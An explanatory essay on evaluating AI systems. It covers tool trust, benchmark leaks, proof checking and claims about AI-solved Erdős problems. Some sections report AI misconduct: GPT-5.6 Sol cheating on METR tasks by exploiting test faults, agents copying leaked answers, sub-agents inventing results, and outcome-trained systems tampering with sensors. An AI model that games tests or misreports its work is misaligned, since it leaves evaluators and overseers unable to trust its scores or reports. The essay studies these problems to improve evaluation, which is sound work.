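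A model can do worse with a faulty tool than with no tool. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school problems with a calculator. The model got 83% right when the calculator worked, 52% when the calculator returned nothing useful, and 14% when the calculator kept returning misleading results. In a separate question-answering test, the model partly recovered when an early search result was wrong but later ones were accurate.

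### Rejecting a right result

Models also make the opposite mistake, rejecting a tool's correct result. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied open models trained to solve mathematics problems with Python. One problem asks for the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. Python returned 17, which is correct, but the model answered 18, the result of its own reasoning. It could have ruled out 18 by checking the point (4, −1), which lies on the curve and has a squared distance from the origin of 16 + 1 = 17.

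The researchers used a language model to examine more than 32,000 responses. In 40% to 60% of the wrong responses, the reasoning conflicted with the tool's output, and in over half of these conflicts the model being tested kept its own conclusion. For every model and problem collection, at least 15% of errors were cases where the model ignored a correct output.

The two studies counted different things, so these figures don't necessarily contradict the arithmetic study. Yang and colleagues altered the tool outputs, so accepting one was always a mistake. Xu and colleagues counted only wrong answers. A model that gave up its own wrong conclusion for a correct output would usually have answered correctly and not been counted, so "over half" probably overstates how often models choose their own conclusion over the tool's output.

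Making a model more sceptical can lead it to reject genuine results as well as false ones. When Yang and colleagues told six models to compare search results with what they already knew, the models adopted fewer false answers (67.6%, down from 75.4%), but their accuracy with genuine results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling them to check conflicting results with further tool calls worked better for code, where they adopted altered numbers 30.4% of the time instead of 40.2% and their accuracy with genuine output stayed at almost 100%.

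Xu and colleagues instead tried to predict when the tool deserved trust, using the model's confidence in the code it had written:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the code, and each p is the highest probability the model assigned to any token at that point. If C is at least 0.96, the software inserts a sentence telling the model to believe the result. Otherwise, it inserts one telling the model to reconsider its code or reasoning. For four tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.80, C is about 0.94, so the model is told to reconsider. This method raised the average accuracy of eight models by 4.1 to 7.5 points.

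The method can miss errors when a model is confident in code that answers the wrong question, as with the AIME program that stopped at base 1,000. The largest model tested had only 32 billion parameters, so the gains may not carry over to stronger models.

Rejecting a bad result helps only if the model has something better to use. The model with the faulty calculator could get 52% of problems right without useful results from it, so ignoring the calculator would have greatly improved its accuracy. A model that correctly distrusts a false exchange rate has to search elsewhere or tell the user it couldn't find the real one.

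### The work that stays with the model

Developers can design tools that leave less reasoning to the model. A music tool could report "major" instead of "D major", which would remove the step that the open models often got wrong. But a bare conclusion gives the model less to check, and all five models followed false ones. A second tool could check the first, although the model would then have to decide whether to trust the second.

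A model that gives the final answer still has to judge whether the results it received answer the question, however much of the work it outsources. In the problem about six consecutive integers, a faster computer could test every set up to a billion, but the model would still need a reason to conclude that no larger set qualifies. It could get a proof from a proof assistant or another model, but it would then have to check whether the proof covers the original problem or an easier one. The model can skip this check only if the software passes the tool's result straight to the user, in which case the developer has decided in advance that the result will answer the question.

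## Test scores as evidence about the system tested

People who build a *benchmark*, a standard set of test questions for AI systems, already know the answers, as the AIME's examiners do. A correct answer is therefore useful only as evidence about the model, and what it shows depends on how the model got it.

### What a benchmark measures

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test for things they can't observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. The paper divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it and a metric that scores performance on the task. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems,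 and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the right one.

GSM8K is scored on final answers, so a high score is good evidence of multi-step reasoning only if the model had no easier way to get those answers.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 81% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of the score. Only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

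### How much found answers raise a score

If a system can find a share f of the answers and solves the rest at a rate p, its score is

f + (1 − f)p

If a system finds the answers to 25% of the questions and would get 40% right by its own reasoning, it scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 55%. The found answers add 15 percentage points, because the system would have got 60% of those questions wrong. A stronger system that would get 90% right on its own gains only 2.5 points, for a score of 92.5%. A leak therefore brings the scores of weak and strong systems closer together, and it can reverse their ranking if only the weaker system searches for the answers.

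The formula assumes that the system uses every answer it can find, and that the questions with findable answers are as hard as the others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide data for a rough check in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. They gave six medical benchmarks to Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent that searches the web over many steps, and used another model to judge whether the pages the agent opened contained the answers.

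The leak was worst on MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The agent's searches turned up the answers to 507 of the 2,089 questions, or 24%, and it got about 95% of those right. Its accuracy on the whole benchmark was 87.3% with search and 72.5% without. If it would have got 72.5% of the 507 questions right without seeing the answers, the leak added about 114 correct answers, or 5.5 percentage points, which is a little over a third of the total gain from search. Much of the rest may have come from ordinary research, although the detection method probably missed some leaks.

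Wang and colleagues report that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, but this figure is doubtful. It seems to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult questions written by experts. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 and 20.8% on those where its searches returned no links to likely benchmark material. But it found explicit answers to only three, which could add at most 2 points. By the same comparison, leaks would have lowered the MedMCQA score by 2.9 points. The questions for which the agent found benchmark pages were probably easier or harder than the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying.

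A large leak can also have a small effect if the system can already answer nearly all the questions without it. On 100 questions from another medical benchmark, Gemini Deep Research opened pages that contained both the question and the answer for 60. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. The formula gives almost exactly this result: 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.97 = 98.8%.

Blocking the source of the leak gives more direct evidence. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found copies of the benchmark on a site that hosts datasets. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Even if that figure means 15 percentage points, the overall score would fall by only about half a point, which matters mainly when two systems are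 nearly tied. Copies on other sites could have raised the scores further.

Searching for information is acceptable in some tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judges it by what would be available in the setting that the test imitates. A programmer who repairs software can read its documentation but can't copy a repair that nobody has written yet. If an agent finds the published repair during a test based on an old fault, its success doesn't show how it would handle a new fault. CAISI found some cases like this in its own records of coding and cybersecurity tests, though successful ones were fairly rare.

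### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating can have a much larger effect when a score depends on a few difficult tasks. The research organisation METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that length means how long the task takes a person, not how long the model runs. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours.

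In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it counted these attempts:

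| Cheating attempts counted as | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

A simplified example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the tester discards the four cheating attempts, the rate is three out of six, or 50%. These rates suggest horizons below, above and at 20 hours, respectively. If the model still succeeds more than half the time on the longest tasks in the set, the tester has to extrapolate, and the estimate can become very large.

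According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. After discarding the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for a user who wants to know how often the model will do a task as instructed. But it may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat, so the lowest estimate may partly reflect that wording.

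Removing the shortcut and running the task again would give better evidence. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, after finding 11 problems that a multi-agent version had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks, the system still got eight right, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Counting all 11 as failures would have understated what it could do. Repeating a long software task is more expensive, and the model may find another shortcut.

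### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Testers can prevent copying and many other shortcuts by taking away the system's tools, but critics may then object that the test is artificial. That objection was part of the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple.

They tested models on four kinds of puzzle whose size they could increase step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. The other puzzles involved swapping coloured checkers, taking people across a river under certain restrictions, and rearranging stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move.

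The models, which included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the decline began at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them a solution method, so that they only had to carry out the steps, made little difference.

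In *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen argued that the models were cutting long answers short and could have been capable of the reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first mistake usually came early. With eight disks, it came at around move 40 of 255. A model that only stopped too soon would have made correct moves until it stopped.

Long solutions could still explain some of the collapse, because each extra move is another chance to make a mistake. If a model got each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve the five-disk puzzle about 73% of the time and the eight-disk puzzle about 8% of the time. Its accuracy would collapse even though it reasoned equally well at every move. But this doesn't explain why Claude failed the river puzzle with three pairs of people. That solution takes only 11 moves, so a model with the same error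 rate would find it about 90% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models may have seen few examples of this puzzle in training.

Another objection was that a model with a code tool could easily solve such puzzles. A short program can solve the Tower of Hanoi by moving all but the largest disk out of the way, moving the largest, and then moving the others on top of it, using the same procedure for each smaller stack. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan recast the "reasoning cliff" as an "agentic gap" in the title of a comment cited in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025).

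Shojaee and colleagues answered that they wanted to assess the models' reasoning, and that tools would defeat this purpose. Programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding the problem. The researchers compared the objection to a student's complaint that software could do the integrals in a maths exam. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out what the student understands.

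This is a good defence of a test without tools, but they also doubt that a model can write complex code or coordinate tools well if it can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps. Later evidence suggests that it sometimes can. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested models on randomly generated logic puzzles, which the models are very unlikely to have seen.

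Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns a row of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. The rule consists of terms, each of which equals 1 only if certain digits are all 1. Each term can be switched on or off, and the output is 1 if an odd number of the switched-on terms equal 1. The model receives the first part of the rule and some examples, and must find the next term by calculating what the known terms contribute to each example and cancelling their effect. For instance, if the output is 1 and exactly one of the known switched-on terms equals 1, the next term must be 0 in that example. With 100 known terms, about 50 are on in each example, so the model must get many small calculations right.

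Without tools, the models became much worse at finding the next term as the number of known terms grew, and smaller models failed with fewer terms. When they could write and run code, their accuracy didn't drop as sharply. They could describe the calculation correctly in a program even when they couldn't carry it out reliably in writing.

OpenAI's Bubeck called the Apple results "wrong" in Quanta Magazine for a different reason, the training quirk that he says newer models lack. Even if he is right about the quirk, the results could still be accurate for the models Apple tested. He gave no new puzzle scores in the article, though he said it would be interesting to revisit the work. Koplow and colleagues found that frontier models can still collapse without tools, but they used a different puzzle, so their results don't refute him.

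Subbarao Kambhampati thinks that the Apple researchers found a limit on how many steps a model's training enables it to follow, and that newer models have a higher limit. Giving a newer model larger and larger puzzles without tools could test both explanations. If Kambhampati is right, the model's accuracy should still collapse, but at a larger puzzle size.

### Tests with tools

The strongest reason to allow tools is that people will use the system with tools. Bean and colleagues discuss *ecological validity*, which is how relevant a test is to real-world settings, and *predictive validity*, which is how well it predicts later performance. A test without tools can be weak on both. An accountant's AI system will have a calculator, so the accountant may learn very little about its future work from its mistakes in written multiplication.

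Closed-book exams can also mislead in the other direction. The AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's results on such problems wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

Han and colleagues recommend testing search agents mainly on tasks that require finding information, since people use these agents to get current facts and research a subject in depth. In their experiments, search roughly tripled one agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam, and blocking the site that hosted the copied answers removed only a small part of the gain. A test without search would not have measured most of what that agent could do for its users.

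The choice of test can reverse the ranking of two models. In Zhou and colleagues' study of spatial questions, the model trained only to use tools did better when it had them, but the model trained only to reason without tools did better when neither had them. An average of the two scores would not help a company choose between the models, because a company whose tools always work should choose the first, while one whose system often loses its connection might do better with the second.

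A test that allows tools still has to exclude help that users won't have. Wang and colleagues suggest giving every agent the same isolated collection of sources, keeping test questions private and publishing records of each search. This collection makes comparisons fairer, but it may be easier to search than the real web. If a company expects its agent to deal with outdated or contradictory pages, the collection should include some.

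### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Developers and outside evaluators also test whether models could help someone cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack. An attacker would probably give the model tools and web access, so a test without them could make a dangerous system look safe.

Testers also need the tool-free result, because it can help them choose safeguards. Suppose a system completes 80% of a set of dangerous tasks with a specialist tool. If it completes only 10% without the tool, restricting access to the tool could greatly reduce the danger, provided attackers can't get a similar one elsewhere. If it completes 75% without the tool, restricting the tool would achieve little, and anyone who stole the model's weights would have most of the capability without it.

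In one of CAISI's cybersecurity tests, models had to exploit a known software flaw to produce a certain effect on a target computer. Several models produced the effect without using that flaw. This shows that they could disrupt the target, but not that they could exploit the flaw. Recording these attempts only as failures would hide information that someone assessing the danger would want.

The uncertainty about GPT-5.6 Sol also affected a safety judgement. METR concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Since its own time-horizon estimates weren't robust, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR reports that this review didn't change its conclusions.

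## Checking research done by AI

Unlike benchmark questions, research questions usually have no known answer, so someone who asks an AI system to do research has to judge the result in another way. A few results can be checked almost completely, such as a formal proof that a proof assistant accepts. For an experiment, a data analysis or a proof in ordinary prose, the finished paper may not contain everything a reader needs to check the result. The record of how the system reached it, including what the system tried and dropped, then becomes part of the evidence.

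### Attempts that the reader cannot see

Suppose a researcher asks an AI agent whether a food supplement improves sleep, and in fact it has no effect. The agent analyses the data in 20 ways, using different measures of sleep and different groups of people. At the usual 5% significance level, each analysis has a 5% chance of showing an effect that isn't there. If the analyses are independent, the chance that at least one of them shows an effect is

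1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The agent then writes a paper about the analysis that showed an effect. Every number in the paper is correct, and anyone who repeats that analysis on the same data will get the same result. But a reader can't tell from the paper that the agent also ran 19 other analyses.

Hidden analyses greatly weaken the evidence for a reported effect. Suppose a single planned analysis would detect a real effect 80% of the time and give a false positive 5% of the time. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 0.80/0.05, or 16. If an AI agent would have reported a success in any of 20 independent analyses, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The reported success then multiplies the odds by at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6, even though the published numbers may be identical.

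A reader who knows about all 20 analyses can correct for them by requiring each to pass at the 0.25% level instead of 5%, which reduces the chance of any false finding to about 4.9%. The reader can also repeat the reported analysis on new data, where a false finding has only a 5% chance of appearing again. Analyses of one data set usually overlap, so the true risk of a false finding is probably below 64%. Human researchers have the same problem, but an agent can run hundreds of analyses in the time a person needs for a few.

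Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a developer can also select among whole papers, by sending many AI-written ones to a conference and reporting only the acceptances. Acceptance depends partly on luck. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 such papers has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

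### What a reader can check in different kinds of research

Kinds of research differ in how much a reader can check without knowing how the system worked. The table starts with the easiest to check:

| Kind of research | What a reader can check from the result | What the reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step, by computer | Confirmation that the formal statement matches the question |
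| Code with tests | Whether the code passes these tests and any new ones | A reason to expect correct output on untested inputs |
| Proof in ordinary prose | Every written step, if the reader is an expert and the writing is clear | Any steps that the author left out |
| Replicable experiment | Whether the effect appears again in new data | Until someone repeats it, a list of all the analyses and excluded data |
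| Literature synthesis | Whether each cited study supports the claim | The searches and the rules for including studies |
| Forecast or policy advice | Very little before the event | The assumptions and reasoning, and the adviser's past results |

A literature review can mislead even if every citation is accurate. If an agent finds 40 relevant studies and cites only the 12 that agree with each other, a reader who checks those 12 will find nothing wrong. The reader can find the other 28 only by checking the record of the agent's search or by searching again.

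A forecast is hard to check even after the event. Suppose one system gives an event an 80% chance, another gives it 60%, and the event happens. That outcome multiplies the odds that the first system is the better forecaster by only 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. A fair comparison needs many forecasts, and a forecast for 2050 can't be checked for decades. Policy advice is even harder to check, because nobody sees what would have happened under the policy the government rejected.

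### From the formal statement to the question

Formal proofs are at the top of the table, but a proof assistant only checks a proof against the statement someone typed into it. If that statement leaves out a condition, as in the AIME problem without the requirement that b is greater than 9, Lean can accept a valid proof of a different problem.

Other mismatches are harder to see. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5 instead of 3. A formula that looks right on paper can therefore mean something else in Lean. Such mistakes are common enough that *Formal Conjectures*, the Reservoir page for Google DeepMind's library of Lean conjectures, invites contributors to correct wrong formal statements.

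*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, noze's blog post about results that OpenAI released in August 2026, describes two more gaps. An author can add an axiom that assumes something instead of proving it, or leave a placeholder called "sorry" where part of a proof should be. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so a careful reader can catch an added one. Some proof methods also rely on Lean's compiler for part of the check, so readers have to trust more software.

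A person therefore still has to compare the formal statement, and the definitions it uses, with the original question. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, but it requires someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, describes Lean versions of "many of the proofs". Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

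For those results, readers mainly need to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one the manuscript claims, and that the proof doesn't rely on added axioms or placeholders. They don't need to know how many other problems the model failed to solve. The remaining 58% need expert readers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) made the same point about an earlier set of AI-generated proofs, saying that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review".

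OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The share withdrawn, 0.4%, isn't an error rate, since nobody could have checked all 722 manuscripts in a day.

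The independent assessments reported since then cover a small part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof.

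Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model didn't solve. The model attempted about 4,000, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The number of failures affects how likely a published proof is to be wrong. Suppose a model writes correct proofs for 400 of 4,000 problems and flawed proofs for the rest, and its developer's screening passes all the correct proofs and 2% of the flawed ones. The developer publishes 400 correct proofs and 72 flawed ones, so about 15% of the published proofs are wrong. If the model had instead solved 3,600 problems, the same screening would pass only eight flawed proofs, or about 0.2% of those published. A reader who sees only the published proofs can't tell these cases apart without checking the proofs. If the developer screened the proofs with Lean, flawed ones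 would almost never pass, so the number of failures would hardly matter.

The real success rate is unknown, because one family can contain several manuscripts and OpenAI published only results that it considered significant. In August, Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't revealed how many problems it had tried without success. In October, it published statistics on attempted problems, estimates of computing power and summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 of the 372 families. But it didn't publish the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose their prompts.

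Publishing the prompts would help readers see how much guidance the model received. Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Several mathematicians suspect that the model also chose some of the questions, because they were too specific for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. If so, the model may have favoured questions it could answer. The proofs could still be correct, but they would be weaker evidence of how well it answers questions mathematicians choose.

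### Two AI papers and their expert reviewers

Kirgis and colleagues studied research in which no proof assistant could check the result. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The papers weren't public when the agents began, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, a separate budget for computing and full access to the web. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

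The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, fixing faults on rented computers and writing code that reproduced every result. But they chose small, artificial or hand-picked data sets and gave up on promising ideas after weak tests. The agent working on tabular data discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector of the kind it had looked for could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

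David Africa, the other reviewer, wrote that the results seemed to come from "post hoc choices", meaning choices made after seeing the data. Kirgis and colleagues used the agents' logs to check for a more serious problem, that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. Seven of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to pick out favourable results. The researchers found no evidence of this in the main agents' work, and the agents had dropped attractive claims when later tests failed to support them. This doesn't contradict Africa's criticism, because an agent can choose its methods badly and still report the results honestly. Readers would have struggled to tell from the papers alone whether the agents had reported their results honestly.

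The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But the AI reviews listed the serious problems alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendation too much weight.

The study is limited because it covers only two questions and because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The reviewers had also already chosen their own approaches to the same questions, and some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Newer models may do better, but a further run on the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same faults, though it used real examples of changing data.

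### Supervising the process

In 2022, Ought argued that developers should use process supervision for research where outcomes are unavailable, such as long-range forecasting, policy and theory. Training on outcomes requires many examples with known results. Developers can collect these quickly for tasks such as predicting what will keep someone watching videos, but not for predicting the effects of a vaccine over 30 years.

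Ought points out that people already trust some work because of how it was done. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. Archaeologists can't observe when someone made a stone tool, but they can date the sediment around it from magnetic minerals. Ought proposes splitting a long research task, such as a literature review, into short steps that people can demonstrate and judge separately.

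Its second argument is about safety. A system trained on a measured outcome learns to improve the measurement, and for a very capable system, tampering with the sensors might be easier than doing the task. The system has less to gain from tampering if people supervise its steps instead.

Splitting up a task has its own problems. If a conclusion depends on 20 steps, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, all 20 are right only about 54% of the time. A reviewer may also approve every step without noticing that the plan omits an important one. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had detailed instructions and repeated reviews but still produced weak research designs. Ought acknowledges that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end on outcomes have replaced more structured ones. Process supervision may therefore produce systems that are easier to inspect but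 less capable, at least until someone finds a good way to divide the work.

### The ignorant client

Even a well-organised record is little use to someone who can't judge it. John Wentworth makes this argument about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't make the client understand that this is impossible.

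Wentworth thinks people who outsource research they don't understand will often be in the client's position. They may ask the wrong question or misread the answer. They may also fail to tell a real expert from a confident fraud, and so train an AI system to sound like an expert instead of being one. Worst of all, they may not notice that anything has gone wrong, and then they can't improve the system by trial and error. He thinks better user interfaces could in principle help a lot, but only if their designers are experts in the subject or work closely with one. He mainly recommends that people who use AI for this research learn more about the subject themselves, and he thinks even partial knowledge would help.

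A published reply to the essay objects that checking an idea is usually easier than inventing it. Otherwise, someone who solved a hard problem could never convince others that the solution was correct. An AI system could also learn to tailor its explanations to its audience. The reply accepts that an explanation could still mislead, and that people who don't understand alignment have no reliable way to test whether good behaviour in training carries over to real alignment research. It concludes that outsourcing could be useful if people proceed slowly and have strong protection against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

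Kirgis and colleagues' study offers some support to both sides. The agents failed to answer the questions in a week, and the reviewers could identify what was wrong and reject the work in days, without answering the questions again. But the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. A company manager who saw hundreds of experiments, reproducible code and an AI tool's favourable review of a draft might have accepted the work.

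The type of result also affects how much easier it is to check than to produce. Freivalds's test checks a large matrix product with a small fraction of the work of calculating it, and someone who knows only basic algebra can see why it works. No similar test exists for whether a researcher chose the right data.

Even when checking is easier, there can be too much to check. If an expert needs 20 hours to check each manuscript, all 722 would take 14,440 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. OpenAI's model used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking per result on average. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first, which would at least have let experts start with those that needed the least checking.

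### Does it matter who did the reasoning?

If a reader can check a step, it makes little difference who carried it out. A sign error invalidates a proof whether a model, a program or a person made it. Outsourced reasoning can even be easier to inspect. When an agent uses a program to analyse data, another researcher can read the code and rerun it, but if the model does the analysis itself, its written working may not reflect how it reached the answer.

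Readers can't always use published steps to judge a result. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read one of OpenAI's manuscripts on a favourite problem and found it unintelligible.

A delegate can also hide steps by returning only a conclusion. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, sub-agents invented or misreported results five times. The main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five before the final draft because it could compare their reports with the experiments. If it had bought the same conclusions from an outside service that kept its data private, it would have had to trust them or repeat the research.

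Who did the reasoning matters more when a step depends on judgement that a reader can't fully check. A record can show that an agent gave up on an idea after a small test, but not whether a larger test would have succeeded. Much of the work in long-range policy advice is like this, and an adviser's past results may be some of the best evidence available. That evidence applies only if the same adviser does the work. If a ministry chooses an AI system because it has judged similar questions well, and the system passes the new question to a different model, the ministry's reason for choosing the system no longer applies.

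## Where a result came from, and whether it is independent

People who say that an AI system solved an open problem usually mean that the answer is right, that nobody had found it before, and that the system worked it out itself. Some of these claims can be true when others are false. If a system copies a correct proof from a forgotten paper, the answer is right, but it isn't new and the system didn't work it out. If the system derives the same proof without ever encountering the paper, it did its own reasoning, but the result still isn't new.

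Claims about a proof's validity, novelty and origin each need their own evidence. A proof assistant can confirm that the proof is valid, but someone has to search the literature to find out whether it is new. Neither check shows how the system arrived at it.

### Ten problems that already had solutions

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left thousands of problems scattered across papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. He marks each one as open or solved, but "open" only means he doesn't know of a solution.

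The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney used to search for missing solutions by hand. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he then tried ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a published solution. He contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had joined OpenAI, and together they used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more problems. Their chapter in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists all ten problems by number and describes the solutions as previously published.

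In October 2025, the OpenAI executive Kevin Weil announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Bloom called it "a dramatic misinterpretation", because GPT-5 had only found papers he had missed. The Decoder reported that the researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts.

Bloom's list gained as much from these answers as it would have from original proofs. Ten problems could move from open to solved, and mathematicians could stop working on them. A published proof may even be better for the list, since other people have had years to find mistakes in it.

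The announcement misled anyone who wanted to know what GPT-5 could do. The ten answers showed that it was good at finding papers, which is especially useful when authors in different fields use different terms for the same idea. They were not evidence that it could solve a problem nobody had already solved.

### Tao's record

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, set up a public wiki to track AI contributions to the Erdős problems. Scientific American reported, in a passage that Human Progress reprinted, that AI tools had helped get about 100 of the problems marked as solved since October. Most of this help was literature search. In many other cases, a model had combined known theorems, often in discussion with a mathematician. In at least two cases, a model had produced an original proof with little human input.

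In January 2026, Tao described four kinds of contribution:

- An AI system finds a short solution by itself, mostly with a standard technique.
- It improves an existing solution, for example by turning a partial answer into a full one.
- It supplies important calculations or steps in a longer collaboration with people.
- People write a difficult paper by mostly traditional means and use AI for secondary tasks such as code, pictures and references.

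He saw a trade-off in these cases: the more the AI had done, the easier or less original the result tended to be.

The wiki can't show how often AI systems succeed, because people are more likely to report a solution than a failed attempt. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes the wiki as an "observational register" of very varied activity.

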